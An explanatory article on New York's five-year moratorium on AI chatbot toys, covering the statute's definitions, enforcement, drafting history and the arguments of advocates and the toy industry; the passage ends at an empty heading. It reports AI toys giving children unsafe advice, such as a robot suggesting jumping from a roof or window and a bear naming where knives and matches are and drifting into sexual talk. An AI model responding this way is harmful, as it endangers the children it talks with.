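# Reactions to New York's five-year ban on AI chatbot toys

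## What New York's law bans and when

New York's chatbot toy law bars anyone for five years from making, distributing or selling children's toys with built-in AI companions. The law is a moratorium, so the ban will expire unless lawmakers renew it. State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Rebecca Kassay sponsored it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on November 24, 2026, and it takes effect on February 22, 2027. It concerns stuffed animals, dolls and robots that use generative AI to hold unscripted conversations with children. Child-safety advocates support the ban, while the toy industry has argued for safety rules instead. The law covers fewer products than the common term "AI toys" suggests, because it uses a strict definition from an older New York law.

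### How an AI toy works

Most of the computing happens outside the toy. A microphone picks up the child's speech, and the toy sends the recording over the internet to remote computers. Software there turns the speech into text and passes it to a language model, an AI system trained on a very large amount of text to predict which words come next. Another program converts the model's reply into a synthetic voice, which the toy's speaker plays. The toy maker usually rents the language model from a model provider such as OpenAI. The maker adds a character (a name and a manner of speaking) and guardrails, the filters and instructions meant to keep replies suitable for children.

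A toy's memory is separate from its language model, which keeps nothing from one request to the next. The toy can refer back to last week's conversation only if the maker stores notes or transcripts and supplies them to the model again. Some toys also record when no child is talking to them. The New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes’ Moratorium on AI Chatbot Toys Passes State Senate* (2026), a press release from the sponsor's office, lists passive recording of family conversations among the toys' privacy risks. Whether a toy stores what a child tells it is a design choice that matters a good deal under New York's law.

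### What counts as a chatbot toy

The final text, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Chatbot Toys* (2026), applies to any "chatbot toy", meaning a children's toy with an AI companion embedded in or integrated with it. The words "integrated with" probably matter for toys whose AI runs on a phone app or a remote server, since a maker could otherwise argue that the toy itself contains no AI. The definitions of "children's toy" and "AI companion" come from other laws, and a product has to meet both.

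For "children's toy" the statute points to federal law. The U.S. Code defines one as a consumer product that its manufacturer designed or intended for a child aged 12 or younger to use in play. Congress wrote that definition for rules on chemicals in plastic toys, and it comes with four factors for deciding the intended age:

- the manufacturer's own statement about intended use, including a label, if that statement is reasonable
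- how packaging, displays, promotion and advertising present the product
- whether consumers commonly recognize the product as meant for children of that age
- the age guidelines that staff of the federal Consumer Product Safety Commission issued in 2002, or their successors

A company therefore cannot exempt a talking rabbit from the law by printing "14+" on the box if the advertising shows six-year-olds. A general-purpose chatbot on a family tablet is not a toy under this test, even if a six-year-old talks to it every day.

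The definition of an AI companion is harder to meet. It stands in section 1700 of New York's General Business Law, which the New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2025) page reproduces. An AI companion is a system using AI that is "designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship with a user" by

1. keeping information on earlier interactions or sessions, and on the user's preferences, in order to personalize the exchange and encourage further use;
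2. asking emotion-based questions that the user did not prompt and that go beyond a direct response; and
3. keeping up an ongoing dialogue about matters personal to the user.

The law joins the three conditions with "and", so a system must meet all of them to count as an AI companion. A toy without an AI companion is not a chatbot toy.

Section 1700 also excludes customer-service bots, tools for a business's internal use, and systems that their makers primarily design and market for efficiency, research or technical assistance. The toy law adopts the whole definition, including these exclusions. The maker of a homework robot might try to use the exclusion for research assistance, though the argument would be weak for a product sold as a child's friend.

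Makers of such toys already have duties under the older law. According to *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*, a summary by the law firm Manatt, since November 5, 2025 anyone who operates or provides an AI companion in New York has had to tell users that they are talking to a machine, at the start of each interaction and at least every three hours in a long session. Operators must also make reasonable efforts to detect talk of suicide or self-harm and refer the user to crisis services.

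### The chatbot law of October 2026

Hochul signed another AI law on October 28, 2026, about four weeks before the toy ban, and it could have changed the definition. It did not. The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) refers back to section 1700 for the meaning of "AI companion" and provides that it does not supersede, amend or repeal the article in which section 1700 stands. (Lawmakers gave both new laws the number article 48, starting at section 1800, so a bare reference to "section 1801" can mean either one.)

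The October law regulates a much larger group of products. It applies to any "covered AI companion", which is a generative AI system that people use in ordinary language, by text or voice, and that gives ongoing, adaptive responses, even if it has no memory and doesn't ask about feelings. From January 1, 2027, operators may not give users under 18 any of a dozen "unsafe" features, and they have to check users' ages before offering those features to anyone. The list includes flattery, sexually explicit material, encouragement to keep conversations secret, and output suggesting that the chatbot is alive or has human emotions. Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, reported that the state attorney general could seek damages, the destruction of data or the shutdown of a chatbot. Civil penalties run up to $25,000 per violation. While the bill was pending,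 the Business Council of New York State objected to its breadth, arguing that it would effectively ban minors from increasingly essential online tools, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*.

A toy company that complies with the October law may also escape the ban. The October list includes unprompted questions about the user's emotions, in nearly the same words as the second condition of section 1700. It also includes the use of personal matters that the user disclosed in an earlier session, which overlaps with the first condition. If a company removes both features by January 1 to comply with the October law, its toy no longer meets the definition of an AI companion and so is no longer a chatbot toy. Read literally, the ban then lets the company keep selling the toy after February 22, even if it still talks.

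### Three toys under the law

Selling chatbot toys in New York becomes illegal on February 22, 2027. For example, a plush bear sold for ages four and up might store a summary of every conversation. On Monday a girl tells it that her dog is ill. On Wednesday the bear starts by asking whether she still feels sad about the dog, and they talk about it for ten minutes. The bear has kept information from an earlier session, raised her feelings without a prompt and continued a conversation about her own life. If the maker designed it to build a relationship this way, it is a chatbot toy under the law.

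A talking toy dinosaur runs on the same language model, but its maker has set it to erase each conversation when the child switches it off. It answers questions about volcanoes and makes up stories. Although most parents would call it an AI toy, it appears to fall outside the ban because it keeps nothing from earlier sessions and does not bring up feelings.

The ban might still cover the dinosaur, however. Section 1700 refers to information on "prior interactions or user sessions", and a language model can follow a conversation only if the software keeps supplying it with the earlier turns. If a court took "prior interactions" to include what the child said two minutes ago, nearly every AI toy would have the required memory, and the dinosaur would fall outside the ban only because it asks no uninvited questions about emotions. Language models sometimes produce such questions even when nobody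 planned for them. The maker could answer that the definition covers what a system is *designed* to do, and a court would then have to look at the maker's instructions to the model as well as at transcripts. Either way, the October law covers the dinosaur, so from January 1 its operator may not let it claim to be alive or flatter the child.

The third toy is a doll that plays one of twelve recorded phrases when a child squeezes its hand. It contains no AI, and neither law covers it, even if one of the phrases is "How do you feel today?"

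### What the ban forbids

No person or business may "manufacture, exchange, hold for sale, distribute, or sell" a chatbot toy in New York. Hughes (2026) reported in *Sale of AI-enabled children's toys to be banned in NY* that this applies to online sellers as well as physical shops. "Hold for sale" means that a retailer cannot keep unsold holiday stock on the shelf after the start date, even if the shop bought it earlier. The law has no exception for private sellers either, so a parent who sells a used chatbot toy would technically be breaking it.

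Owning and playing with an AI chatbot toy remain legal. The toy ban also does not stop companies from running the service behind toys that families already have. The October law matters more for those toys because it regulates what an operator provides to a child, regardless of when the toy was bought.

The attorney general enforces the ban and may ask a court to stop a violation and impose civil penalties of up to $15,000 per day for each violation. A single violation that lasted 30 days could bring penalties of up to $450,000. The statute does not define how to count violations, so the total could vary greatly depending on whether a court counts each toy sold or each model on offer. The attorney general does not have to prove that a toy injured anyone. The statute does not expressly give parents a right to sue.

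### Can the state fine a shop?

The ban applies to everyone who makes or sells a chatbot toy. The enforcement clause is narrower and lets the attorney general act against "an operator", defined as whoever "operates or provides an AI companion in a children's toy". A company that sells a chatbot toy and runs its conversation service is plainly an operator. It is unclear whether the term also covers a shop that buys the toys from a wholesaler and resells them.

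There are decent arguments that a shop counts as an operator. In ordinary English, a store that sells a child a toy containing an AI companion has provided the companion. Manatt reads the older law's similar definition to cover both a companion's developer and those who provide it to users. If retailers were not operators, the ban on selling would have no penalty of its own for many of the businesses that sell the toys.

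The text also gives shops an argument that selling alone does not make them operators. Its definition of a "user" excludes any "operator, agent, affiliate, developer, manufacturer, seller, reseller, distributor, or commercial provider", a list that would hardly need the word "seller" if every seller were already an operator. The drafting history supports the same argument, because the first version of the bill let the attorney general sue any person or firm that violated the article, and lawmakers later replaced those words with "an operator". A judge could well treat that change as deliberate.

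A shop that stocks a chatbot toy in March 2027 will be breaking the law, but its lawyers could reasonably argue that this statute doesn't let the attorney general fine it. Few large chains would want to test that argument in court, because section 63(12) of New York's Executive Law separately lets the attorney general sue businesses over repeated illegal acts. The ban is less likely to apply to a model provider, since renting out a language model is not making or selling a toy.

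### The dates

The law takes effect on the ninetieth day after it became law, which is February 22, 2027, counting from November 24. It therefore does not cover the 2026 holiday season, and Hughes reported that Hochul used the signing to warn parents to choose carefully in the meantime.

The statute expires on February 22, 2032, five years after it takes effect. Hughes says the ban runs "through 2031", which is a few weeks short. According to the release from Gounardes's office, lawmakers can then extend the ban or allow the toys back on sale, with or without new regulation.

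### The study that lawmakers dropped

Gounardes presented the bill as a pause "so experts can study the impact on kids". The first print of the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Chatbot Toys* (2026), which he introduced on March 10, required such a study. The secretary of state, the commissioner of mental health, the attorney general and the head of the state's digital governance office had to publish a report within four years of the start date, a year before the ban ended. The bill listed fourteen subjects for the report, including the toys' educational value, children's emotional dependence on them, whether parents use the parental controls, and what companies do with the recordings.

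The final law does not require a study. An Assembly print of May 8, the New York State Assembly's *Prohibition on Chatbot Toys* (2026), removed that requirement and the wider enforcement clause. A comparison of the versions on the New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A11144B* (2026) page shows that the next print also removed the severability clause, which would have kept the rest of the law in force if a court struck down one part.

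| | First version (March 10) | Assembly print of May 8 | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official study | Due within four years | None | None |
| Whom the attorney general may sue | Any violator | An operator | An operator |
| Start | 60th day after becoming law | 90th day | 90th day |
| Severability clause | Yes | Yes | No |

The amended bill no longer included a task force to study the toys during the moratorium, but some descriptions of it still did. The release from Gounardes's office on June 2, the day the Senate passed the amended text, described the task force, and MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing*, an update from a firm that tracks state legislation, repeated the claim. State agencies can still study the toys on their own initiative, and universities will presumably continue to. But nobody has to report anything before February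 2032, and the legislature may have to decide on renewal with whatever research exists by then. This weakens the argument for the ban as a research pause, though it doesn't affect the argument that the toys are unsafe to sell now.

The text could still change. MultiState notes that a New York governor can use chapter amendments (follow-up bills that revise a law after the legislature has passed it), and such a deal could restore the study or settle who counts as an operator. Governors sometimes record these deals in an approval memorandum issued with the signature, but Hughes's report on the signing mentions neither a memorandum nor an agreed amendment.

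### Main events, March to early December 2026

The Assembly dates up to June 2 come from the *A 11144* (2026) page on FastDemocracy, a bill-tracking service. California's law on AI toys and Amazon's removal of such toys from its store are related, but they came before New York signed its law or had their own causes.

- **March 10:** Gounardes introduces the bill in the Senate, with the study.
- **April 24:** Kassay introduces the matching bill in the Assembly.
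- **May 8:** An amended Assembly version drops the study and limits enforcement to operators.
- **May 14:** A further Assembly version drops the severability clause.
- **June 2:** The Senate passes the bill, and the Assembly takes up the Senate's version in place of its own.
- **First week of June:** The Assembly passes the bill before the legislature adjourns.
- **October 28:** Hochul signs the law on unsafe chatbot features for minors.
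- **November, before the signing:** The consumer group U.S. PIRG publishes a report on what AI toys say to children.
- **November 24:** Hochul signs the toy ban at Grandma's Place, the Harlem store that King (2026), in *New York bans AI chatbot toys*, names as the site.
- **Early December:** Shops may still sell chatbot toys, with the start of the ban about eleven weeks away.

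## The case for the ban: sponsors and child-safety advocates

Supporters of the ban argue that a company should have to show that a chatbot is safe for young children before putting it in a toy, and that no company has done so. Hochul, the two sponsors and the advocacy groups largely agree on the reasons for the ban, but some want a pause while regulators write rules, and others doubt that a chatbot belongs in a toy at all.

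### What the sponsors and their allies said

Gounardes, who has three young children, opposed the toys before he had a bill. At an AI event on March 8, 2026, he said there was "no way in hell" he thought a teddy bear or Barbie doll should have a chatbot in it, according to City & State's *Gounardes wants moratorium on sale of AI chatbot-enabled kids’ toys* (2026). A spokesperson for Hochul said only, at the time, that the governor would review any bill that passed both houses. In the New York State Senate release on the June vote, Gounardes compared the toys to Talky Tina, the living doll in a 1963 episode of *The Twilight Zone*, and accused technology companies of putting profits before children's safety.

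By November 24 Hochul was making the argument herself, telling the news conference at the signing that some toys were "planting ideas" and using explicit language that no parent would want a small child to hear, Hughes reported. Kassay said more generally in a statement that consumer protections, especially for young people, "must keep up with rapidly evolving technologies".

Two advocates welcomed the law in comments published the next day (Giella, 2026, *Five biggest toys banned for children in New York*). R.J. Cross, who directs the Our Online Life campaign at the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, the consumer group that tests AI toys, was glad to see states regulating AI to protect children. Jo Frost, television's "Supernanny" and chief adviser to the British nonprofit Alliance 4 Children, hoped other states would copy New York and said that "children must never be the testing ground" for technology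 that could harm their development. Her colleague J. Paul Wright said on December 3 that New York and California "stand almost alone", and that the British government had the power to act but had not used it (Giella, 2026, *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns*).

Much of the reasoning behind these statements comes from releases, advisories and letters that advocacy groups published in the year before the law, some of them in support of California's bill.

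### A machine that acts as a friend

Gounardes's office argues that children under five cannot yet tell an AI from a human, and that the toys build emotional attachment because they are always available and fit their replies to the child. Human playmates get bored, want a turn and sometimes say no, so a child who spends hours with a toy that does none of this gets less practice in empathy and in adapting to other people. The office considers the risk greatest for children who are lonely or who have depression, anxiety or autism.

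Supporters find children's attachment to the toys more worrying because companies can make money from it. The June release describes toys with virtual currencies, paid extras and subscriptions, so a child who has come to depend on a companion can suddenly run into a paywall or a time limit. In her statement at the signing, Hochul also listed the manipulation of children's feelings as a danger. In March, Senator Gillibrand's office (2026) wrote to the Federal Trade Commission, the U.S. consumer protection agency, citing warnings from the pediatrician Jenny Radesky and the psychologist Jean Twenge that AI companies exploit young children's trust and push them toward AI at the expense of real-world learning.

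Supporters also worry that AI toys may replace time with people. The psychologist Mitch Prinstein said in *AI is not a Toy*, a release from the consumer group Public Citizen that predates the signing, that human contact in the first years of life is critical for language and brain development. He did not think society was ready to let AI replace a child's time with a caring adult. Ilana Beller, who directs state AI policy at Public Citizen, said in the same release that parents do not leave young children alone in a room to talk with adult strangers. According to survey figures in Gounardes's release, nearly two-thirds of parents fear AI toys will cut into time with friends and family.

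This part of the case fits the New York law best, because the ban covers only toys that simulate a lasting relationship. The law covers toys for children up to 12, but the argument is stronger for toddlers than for older children, since a ten-year-old will usually know that a robot is a machine. Supporters can answer that people become attached to chatbots even when they know what they are. Megan Garcia spoke out against AI toys for this reason in Public Citizen's release. Her teenage son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot on the Character.AI service. His case shows that such attachment can be dangerous, but it involved an app and an older child, so it doesn't show how often a toy would produce it.

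### Models built for adults

Cross objects mainly to the language model inside the toy. Toy makers pay for access to general-purpose models. Cross told Giella that the AI companies themselves say they designed these models for adults. OpenAI, for instance, tells the public that ChatGPT is not for children under 13. The toy maker then has to add guardrails good enough for a four-year-old, and Cross said PIRG's tests had found for the second year in a row that makers cannot always do this.

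Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, said in its *AI Toys Advisory* (2025), published a year before the signing, that most AI toys run on the same leading models as the chatbots that have held sexual conversations with young users or encouraged self-harm. The advisory also warns that these models "hallucinate", producing false statements or replies that their programmers never intended. Common Sense Media (2026), a nonprofit that reviews media and technology for families, called the pairing of adult training data with child-focused packaging "a dangerous mismatch" in the risk assessment accompanying its January guidance on AI toys.

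An example in the June release shows why filters may not be enough. A tester told a Miko robot about jumping off a bunk bed and asked where else to jump from. The robot suggested a tree, a bench, the roof or a window, and added a reminder to be safe. Nothing in the exchange is obscene, and a filter for forbidden words or topics would probably have allowed it. The robot lacked the judgment of a babysitter, who would have understood what the child was about to do.

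On its own, though, this argument supports better toys rather than a ban. If the problem comes from general-purpose models, a company could build a model for children, test it on conversations like the one about the bunk bed, and sell toys that use it. Supporters of the ban also need a reason to think that passing such tests would not make a toy acceptable.

### A toy that can change after the sale

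They find that reason in how the toys work. The model runs on remote computers, so a company can replace it or rewrite its instructions without touching the toy. On November 23, the day before Hochul signed the law, a coalition of more than 155 groups and experts made this point in a letter to Amazon and eBay. Verghese (2026), writing for Fairplay in *Amazon, eBay AI Toy Sales Must Stop, Says Global Coalition*, said that a toy that behaves one way today could behave very differently tomorrow. In April, the California advocacy group Children Now (2026) similarly argued in a fact sheet on that state's bill that a single flaw could affect millions of children at once, especially because updates can change a toy's behavior after purchase.

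Even a careful test of an AI toy covers only the version that the company was running that week, whereas a laboratory that checks one wooden train for lead paint learns something about every train from the same batch, and the paint will be the same next year. Lennon Torres of the Heat Initiative, an advocacy group that joined Public Citizen's release, complained that the safety system has standards for choking hazards, lead paint and sharp edges but none for what a chatbot may tell a six-year-old.

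Remote updates can also make toys safer. A company can fix a bad guardrail overnight in every home, while the maker of a bear with loose eyes has to recall it. But the child's safety then depends on the company's diligence for as long as the toy is in use, and supporters of the ban don't trust companies to be that diligent. In Common Dreams' *AI Toys Talking to Kids About Bondage and Weapons Intensifies Demand* (2026), a December 3 report on calls for more state bans, one advocate said that "we cannot rely on corporations" to judge the safety of products that children cuddle.

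New York's law only partly addresses this concern. A company could sell a talking toy without memory in March 2027 and then switch on memory and questions about feelings through an update in April. Such an update would probably have to be blocked under the October law on chatbot features for minors.

### Proof before sale

The coalition concludes from this that "the precautionary principle applies". Under that principle, when a product might do serious harm and the evidence is still incomplete, the seller must show that it is safe, so the public does not have to wait for proof of injury. Governments already treat new medicines this way. The coalition wants AI toys to stay off sale until independent tests show that they are safe, with tests covering psychological, developmental and privacy harms as well as physical ones. Rachel Franz, who runs Fairplay's program on early childhood, said that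 "no AI toy has been proven safe and beneficial for children".

The coalition sees the alternative as withdrawing toys one at a time after somebody has found harm, which means the first buyers' children test them. J.B. Branch of Public Citizen argued in an earlier memo that parents should not be responsible for judging whether an AI toy is safe. A parent in a shop cannot see which model a toy uses, let alone how it will respond after an hour of conversation. For the 2026 holidays, however, parents in New York still have to judge for themselves. According to *Hochul signs five-year ban on AI chatbot toys in New York* (2026), a staff report on the news site Fingerlakes1.com, the governor advised them to find out what data a toy gathers, whether it has a built-in AI companion and whether it can talk freely with a child.

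Supporters argue, in effect, that children lose very little if AI toys are delayed. This is their reply to the usual complaint about the precautionary principle, that a strict version would block almost anything new because nobody can prove a product completely safe. A child without a talking bear still has blocks, dolls, crafts and puzzles, which Gounardes's office says teach problem-solving and social skills that a chatbot toy cannot. Julie Scelfo, the founder of Mothers Against Media Addiction, addressed the harm of not acting, saying in Public Citizen's release that waiting until more families suffer would be "a huge mistake". The dispute probably depends mostly on how much AI toys offer children. If they offer little, even a fairly small risk justifies a five-year delay. But supporters would need stronger evidence of harm if good ones could teach a child to read or help a shy child practice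 talking, because children would miss those benefits during the ban.

### A pause or a lasting ban?

Cross is one of the ban's more flexible supporters. She welcomed the New York law as a pause that gives AI companies, toy makers, retailers and regulators time to work out what role AI should have in children's lives, "if any". She told Giella there could be room for toys that are really educational tools, though she doesn't think the current products qualify. PIRG's recommendations also assume that the industry will continue. The group asks companies to give parents more controls, be more open about safety and avoid designing toys as children's friends. *Amazon Removing AI-Powered Toys After Series of “Chucky”-Like Incidents* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes a December 2 statement about Amazon in which Cross said there was still no consensus on how, or whether, AI should be part of childhood.

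Alliance 4 Children and the Fairplay coalition set a safety condition for AI toys rather than a fixed waiting period. Wright said that AI toys have no place in a toy box until somebody has independently proven them safe, so in principle a toy that passed such tests could return to sale. Franz sometimes goes further. In her December comments to Giella, she asked retailers to stop selling AI toys altogether, arguing that children need human relationships and offline play, an objection no safety test would answer.

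Public Citizen takes the hardest line. It has drafted a model state bill that would prohibit all AI toys, whereas New York bans only those with AI companions. A talking dinosaur that forgets every conversation could remain on sale in New York but not under Public Citizen's bill. In January, Common Sense Media advised parents to avoid AI toys for children aged five and under and to use "extreme caution" for those aged 6 to 12, an age group that New York's ban covers in full.

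Gounardes has sounded like both camps. His remark in March about teddy bears and Barbie dolls suggested that a safe version was unlikely, but he has since presented the law as a temporary pause. Similarly, Steve Padilla, the state senator behind California's moratorium, said in September that the moratorium would let the state "hit the pause button" and get the protections right.

### Why there will be no AI Elmo

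The maker of *Sesame Street* had already refused to build such toys. Sherrie Westin, chief executive of the nonprofit Sesame Workshop, explained the decision in *Sesame Workshop CEO says you'll never see an AI-powered Elmo toy* (Rogelberg, 2026). The interview was published on November 17, a week before the signing, so it was not a response to New York's law. Westin said that Sesame Workshop could have made a lot of money from an AI toy but was not going to make one. The organization does use AI, under principles it calls the "AI ABCs", but Westin ruled out AI-powered toys that resemble living characters.

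She said an AI Elmo would risk "competing with the important connection between adult and child". Her reason differs from most arguments about guardrails because it would apply even if the toy never said anything inappropriate. The risk might be greater with a good toy, because a small child who already loves Elmo would have more reason to prefer its company.

Sesame Workshop gave up income to act on this view, which makes Westin's statement more persuasive. But it also has a valuable reputation to protect, and one bad transcript could have damaged the Elmo brand for years. Opponents of a ban could cite the decision as evidence that a careful company will stay out of the market without a law.

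### What will five years prove?

Supporters demand proof that the toys are safe, but they still have to explain how a temporary ban will produce it. New York's law expires in February 2032 whether or not anyone has tested the toys by then. After that, the toys can be sold again unless their opponents win a new vote. This is nearly the reverse of the precautionary principle, under which the toys would stay off sale until their makers had shown them to be safe.

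Gounardes replied, and repeated on the day of the signing, that the pause gives New York time to study the toys' effects on children and develop safeguards. The law no longer requires a study, so that depends on researchers choosing to do the work.

Cross and the supporters of California's law give a more modest answer that holds up better, which is that they want time to write rules. Children Now called existing toy regulations outdated and asked for four years to modernize them. Legislators could write a testing standard for chatbots in toys that requires retesting after major updates, without first settling whether AI companions harm children's development in the long run. However, New York's law does not require anyone to write that standard.

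The coalition's demand for independent tests would make sales depend on evidence, but the coalition addressed it to Amazon and eBay. The demands that Verghese lists do not specify who would run the tests or what would count as a pass. New York's law also gives companies little reason to pay for such tests early, because a companion toy that passed them all in 2028 would still be illegal to sell in the state until 2032.

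## The case against the ban: the toy industry and researchers who want rules instead

Opponents of the ban argue that lawmakers should set rules for AI toys and leave them on sale. The Toy Association, which represents American toy makers, took this position when Hochul signed the law. A researcher and a free-market think tank had made more detailed arguments months earlier against a similar bill in California. Some of their points are weaker against New York's law, which covers fewer products.

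The ban drew little public criticism in the first days after the signing. Hughes quoted no opponents in his report. Two days later, The Dispute Index's summary, *AI chatbot toy ban* (2026), listed only the Toy Association as opposing Hochul and the sponsors.

### The Toy Association's position

The association published its response under the headline "New York Governor Signs AI Chatbot Toy Bill into Law". According to The Dispute Index, it opposes moratoriums, supports a "study approach" to children's safety and is developing safety guidelines for AI toys. The law imposes a five-year ban and does not provide for a study.

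The Toy Association had announced the guidelines eight months earlier in *AI in Toys* (2026), a notice to members dated March 24. It said it was working with member companies and outside lawyers on "rigorous, voluntary AI guidelines specific to the toy industry". The notice didn't explain what the guidelines would cover or when they would be ready, and they were still in development in November. Without a text, lawmakers cannot tell whether the guidelines would have prevented any of the conversations that alarmed them. A careless company could also ignore the guidelines, because they are voluntary.

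The association's existing policy gives some idea of what it might propose. In a statement on AI and connected toys, reaffirmed in October 2025, The Toy Association calls data minimization (collecting and keeping as little information as possible) central to protecting privacy. It praises the Federal Trade Commission for accepting voice-activated toys whose makers delete each recording promptly after the toy recognizes the request. A toy that followed this practice and also kept no transcript would probably fall outside New York's ban. But deleting recordings does not stop a toy from giving dangerous advice or acting upset when a child has to leave.

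Individual toy makers had defended their products in similar terms a year before the signing. In an NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2025), Curio said it had "meticulously designed" its guardrails to protect children, and encouraged parents to monitor conversations through its app. Ritvik Sharma, a senior vice president at Miko, told NPR that facial recognition on the Miko 3 robot was optional, that the images never left the device and that parents could close a shutter over the camera. These answers may reassure parents who worry about privacy, but they do little to address the objection to a machine acting as a child's friend.

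### Lobbying from March to November

The association sent its March notice two weeks after Gounardes introduced his bill. The notice listed the New York and California proposals as the two aimed specifically at AI toys, out of more than 100 AI bills in over 30 states since December. Much of the lobbying it announced was in Washington. The association's leaders planned to meet administration officials and members of Congress on April 6 and 7, with AI on the agenda, and to bring association members to Capitol Hill from June 9 to 11. The notice also summarized a March 20 White House framework that urged Congress to protect minors who use AI and to avoid a different set of rules in every state.

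On June 1, The Toy Association told members in its *AI Companion Chatbot Legislation Update* (2026) that both New York bills were awaiting floor votes. The Senate passed its bill the next day. In the update, the association also said it was working with an industry coalition in negotiations over two broader California chatbot bills, but described no such effort in New York. Neither notice asked members to oppose the New York bill, though the association may have lobbied lawmakers or the governor privately.

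AI toys also competed with tariffs for the association's attention. Its chief policy officer, Kathrin Belliveau, told Hill (2026), in *The Policy of Play*, that her priorities for the year were tariffs and safety, including the safety of AI toys. She called zero tariffs on toys the "top priority throughout 2025 and into 2026".

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2026), a technology trade group, asked Hochul in a July 1 letter to veto a separate bill restricting chatbot features for minors, which she signed in October. The letter is easy to mistake for opposition to the toy ban because both measures deal with children and AI companions.

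### Learning from toys on the market

Sameer Hinduja, who studies how young people use technology, made the fullest argument against a moratorium in *Banning AI Toys for Four Years Won't Make Kids Safer* (2026). It appeared on August 26, three months before the New York signing. Hinduja concedes that researchers have "very little to offer on AI toys yet". Supporters of a ban see that lack of knowledge as a reason to wait, but Hinduja expects a ban to prolong it. He says short laboratory studies cannot show how a year of ordinary use affects a developing child, and he wants researchers to study those effects while the toys are in homes.

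Hinduja also argues that public testing already works. His example is Kumma, a teddy bear that told PIRG's testers in 2025 where to find knives and matches and drifted into sexual conversation. After PIRG published its findings, the maker withdrew the bear and ran a safety audit, and OpenAI suspended the maker's access for breaching its policies. The version that later went on sale did not give fire-lighting instructions or talk about sex. Hinduja concludes that a company that reacts this quickly to criticism would also follow enforceable rules.

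Kumma shows that a company can repair a toy, but it is a single case. PIRG found the fault only after the bear had gone on sale, and the maker had lost access to its model provider, which gave it a stronger reason to act than bad publicity alone. The wider market was slower to improve. PIRG's next report, published on November 17, 2026, described a toy that listed where to find knives in the home and explained how to light a match, according to The Dispute Index. Hinduja wrote before that report came out.

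### Careful companies and careless ones

A ban may also discourage companies from making their toys safer. Hinduja compares a hypothetical toy that gives parents a transcript of every conversation, deletes it after 90 days and has working parental controls with one that has none of these features. California's bill would prohibit both. Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* (2026), testimony that the free-market group submitted in March, makes the same point: "no level of safety makes their product legal to sell".

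Under New York's less restrictive law, Hinduja's carefully designed toy could stay on sale if it kept transcripts only for parents and did not act as a companion. Toy makers therefore have a reason to remove companion features but not to make companion toys safer, since even an excellent one would be illegal to sell.

### Is a talking bear a new kind of attachment?

Gounardes and his allies worry that children will become attached to the toys. Hinduja replies that children have always confided in stuffed animals, carried them everywhere and grieved when they lost them, and that developmental researchers regard this as healthy. Unlike a stuffed animal, an AI toy talks back, and its answers may be false, unsafe or insensitive to a child's distress. He thinks lawmakers can regulate what a toy says and how it responds without banning it.

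Hinduja is more concerned about the virtual girlfriends and boyfriends that children download privately, which he calls "endlessly available and endlessly agreeable". Gounardes's office makes almost the same complaint about AI toys in its release on the New York State Senate vote. The two sides largely agree on what makes a chatbot unhealthy for a child, but they picture the toys being used in different settings. Hinduja describes a toy that a parent sets up with the child at the kitchen table and monitors through an app. But a child may just as easily take a plush companion to bed, with nobody reading the transcript. How often each of these happens matters more to this dispute than whether children love their teddy bears, and researchers could measure it.

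### Children may use chatbots on phones instead

Hinduja also objects that a toy ban ignores the chatbots children are most likely to use. A child without an AI toy may still be able to use a chatbot on a tablet or a parent's phone. In a national study he published with Justin Patchin in spring 2026, three in five U.S. teenagers said they had used a conversational chatbot. Nearly half of those users reported at least one harmful experience, such as manipulation, inappropriate conversation or encouragement to harm themselves.

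These figures show that chatbots on phones are a serious problem, but they don't show that children would switch to them if they couldn't get AI toys. They also describe teenagers, while New York's ban covers toys for children up to 12. A ten-year-old might well open an app instead, but a three-year-old who wants a talking rabbit seems less likely to. New York has also partly answered this objection with its October law, which will restrict chatbots on phones and tablets from January 1.

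### Lost learning and foreign competitors

The Reason Foundation warned that California's bill could cover tutoring tools and interactive learning platforms, because the bill defined a toy as a product designed for play by anyone under 18. New York's age limit and its stricter test for what counts as an AI companion exclude many of those products. A reading robot for seven-year-olds would still be illegal if it also acted as a companion.

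Common Sense Media's January 2026 survey, *AI in the Toy Box*, found that nearly half of parents had bought an AI toy or considered buying one, and many hoped it would help their children learn or behave well. Those hopes are not evidence that the toys teach anything. The Reason Foundation itself calls the technology "potentially beneficial" and cites no measured gains in learning.

Its testimony also predicts that foreign companies will keep developing AI toys while California developers are restricted. This objection applies to New York too, because its law bans manufacture as well as sale. A Brooklyn start-up could not build a chatbot toy in the state even if it planned to sell the toy only in Texas, where a foreign competitor could sell one freely. Within New York, the ban covers online sellers, but the attorney general would probably find it harder to collect a penalty from a small overseas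 seller than from a national chain.

### Who would write the rules?

Opponents of a ban want different kinds of rules. The Toy Association is writing voluntary guidelines. Hinduja wants enforceable standards and supports the recommendations of University of Cambridge researchers who observed young children with an AI toy. The researchers called for companies to test toys with children before release and to label them clearly, so parents know what a toy records and what age the company tested it for. The Reason Foundation wants California to extend its existing approach to toy safety, in which the state identifies a hazard, sets a standard and holds manufacturers to it.

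Brookings' *What happens when the toy talks back* also calls for regulation and says that "the goal is not to ban innovation". It asks policymakers to regulate where a toy's data goes, how the toy responds when a child is upset or confused, and whether it adds to the child's human relationships or replaces them. It would be hard to write a pass-or-fail test for the last requirement. That requirement is also close to the sponsors' concern, so the article does not clearly belong to either side.

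The federal agency for toy safety is unlikely to write such rules. In *Acting Chairman Peter A. Feldman of the U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission*, a February speech at the industry's Toy Fair, Feldman (2026) said that the commission does not regulate content and looked to the industry to set standards. The commission's methods are better suited to a loose button that a child might swallow than to a conversation that might make a child dependent. For now, standards are left to the states or to the industry's own unpublished guidelines.

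A Maryland bill would regulate AI toys without banning them. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *Maryland's AI Toy Safety Act*, a panel would independently audit the toys, review whether manufacturers were complying and recommend changes to the law. The panel would report to legislators every year from December 2027. New York's law requires no comparable report.

Hinduja and the coalition led by Fairplay both want companies to test AI toys before selling them. Until those tests exist, the coalition would keep the toys off sale, while Hinduja would leave them on the market and rely on public scrutiny.

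### Could research continue under New York's law?

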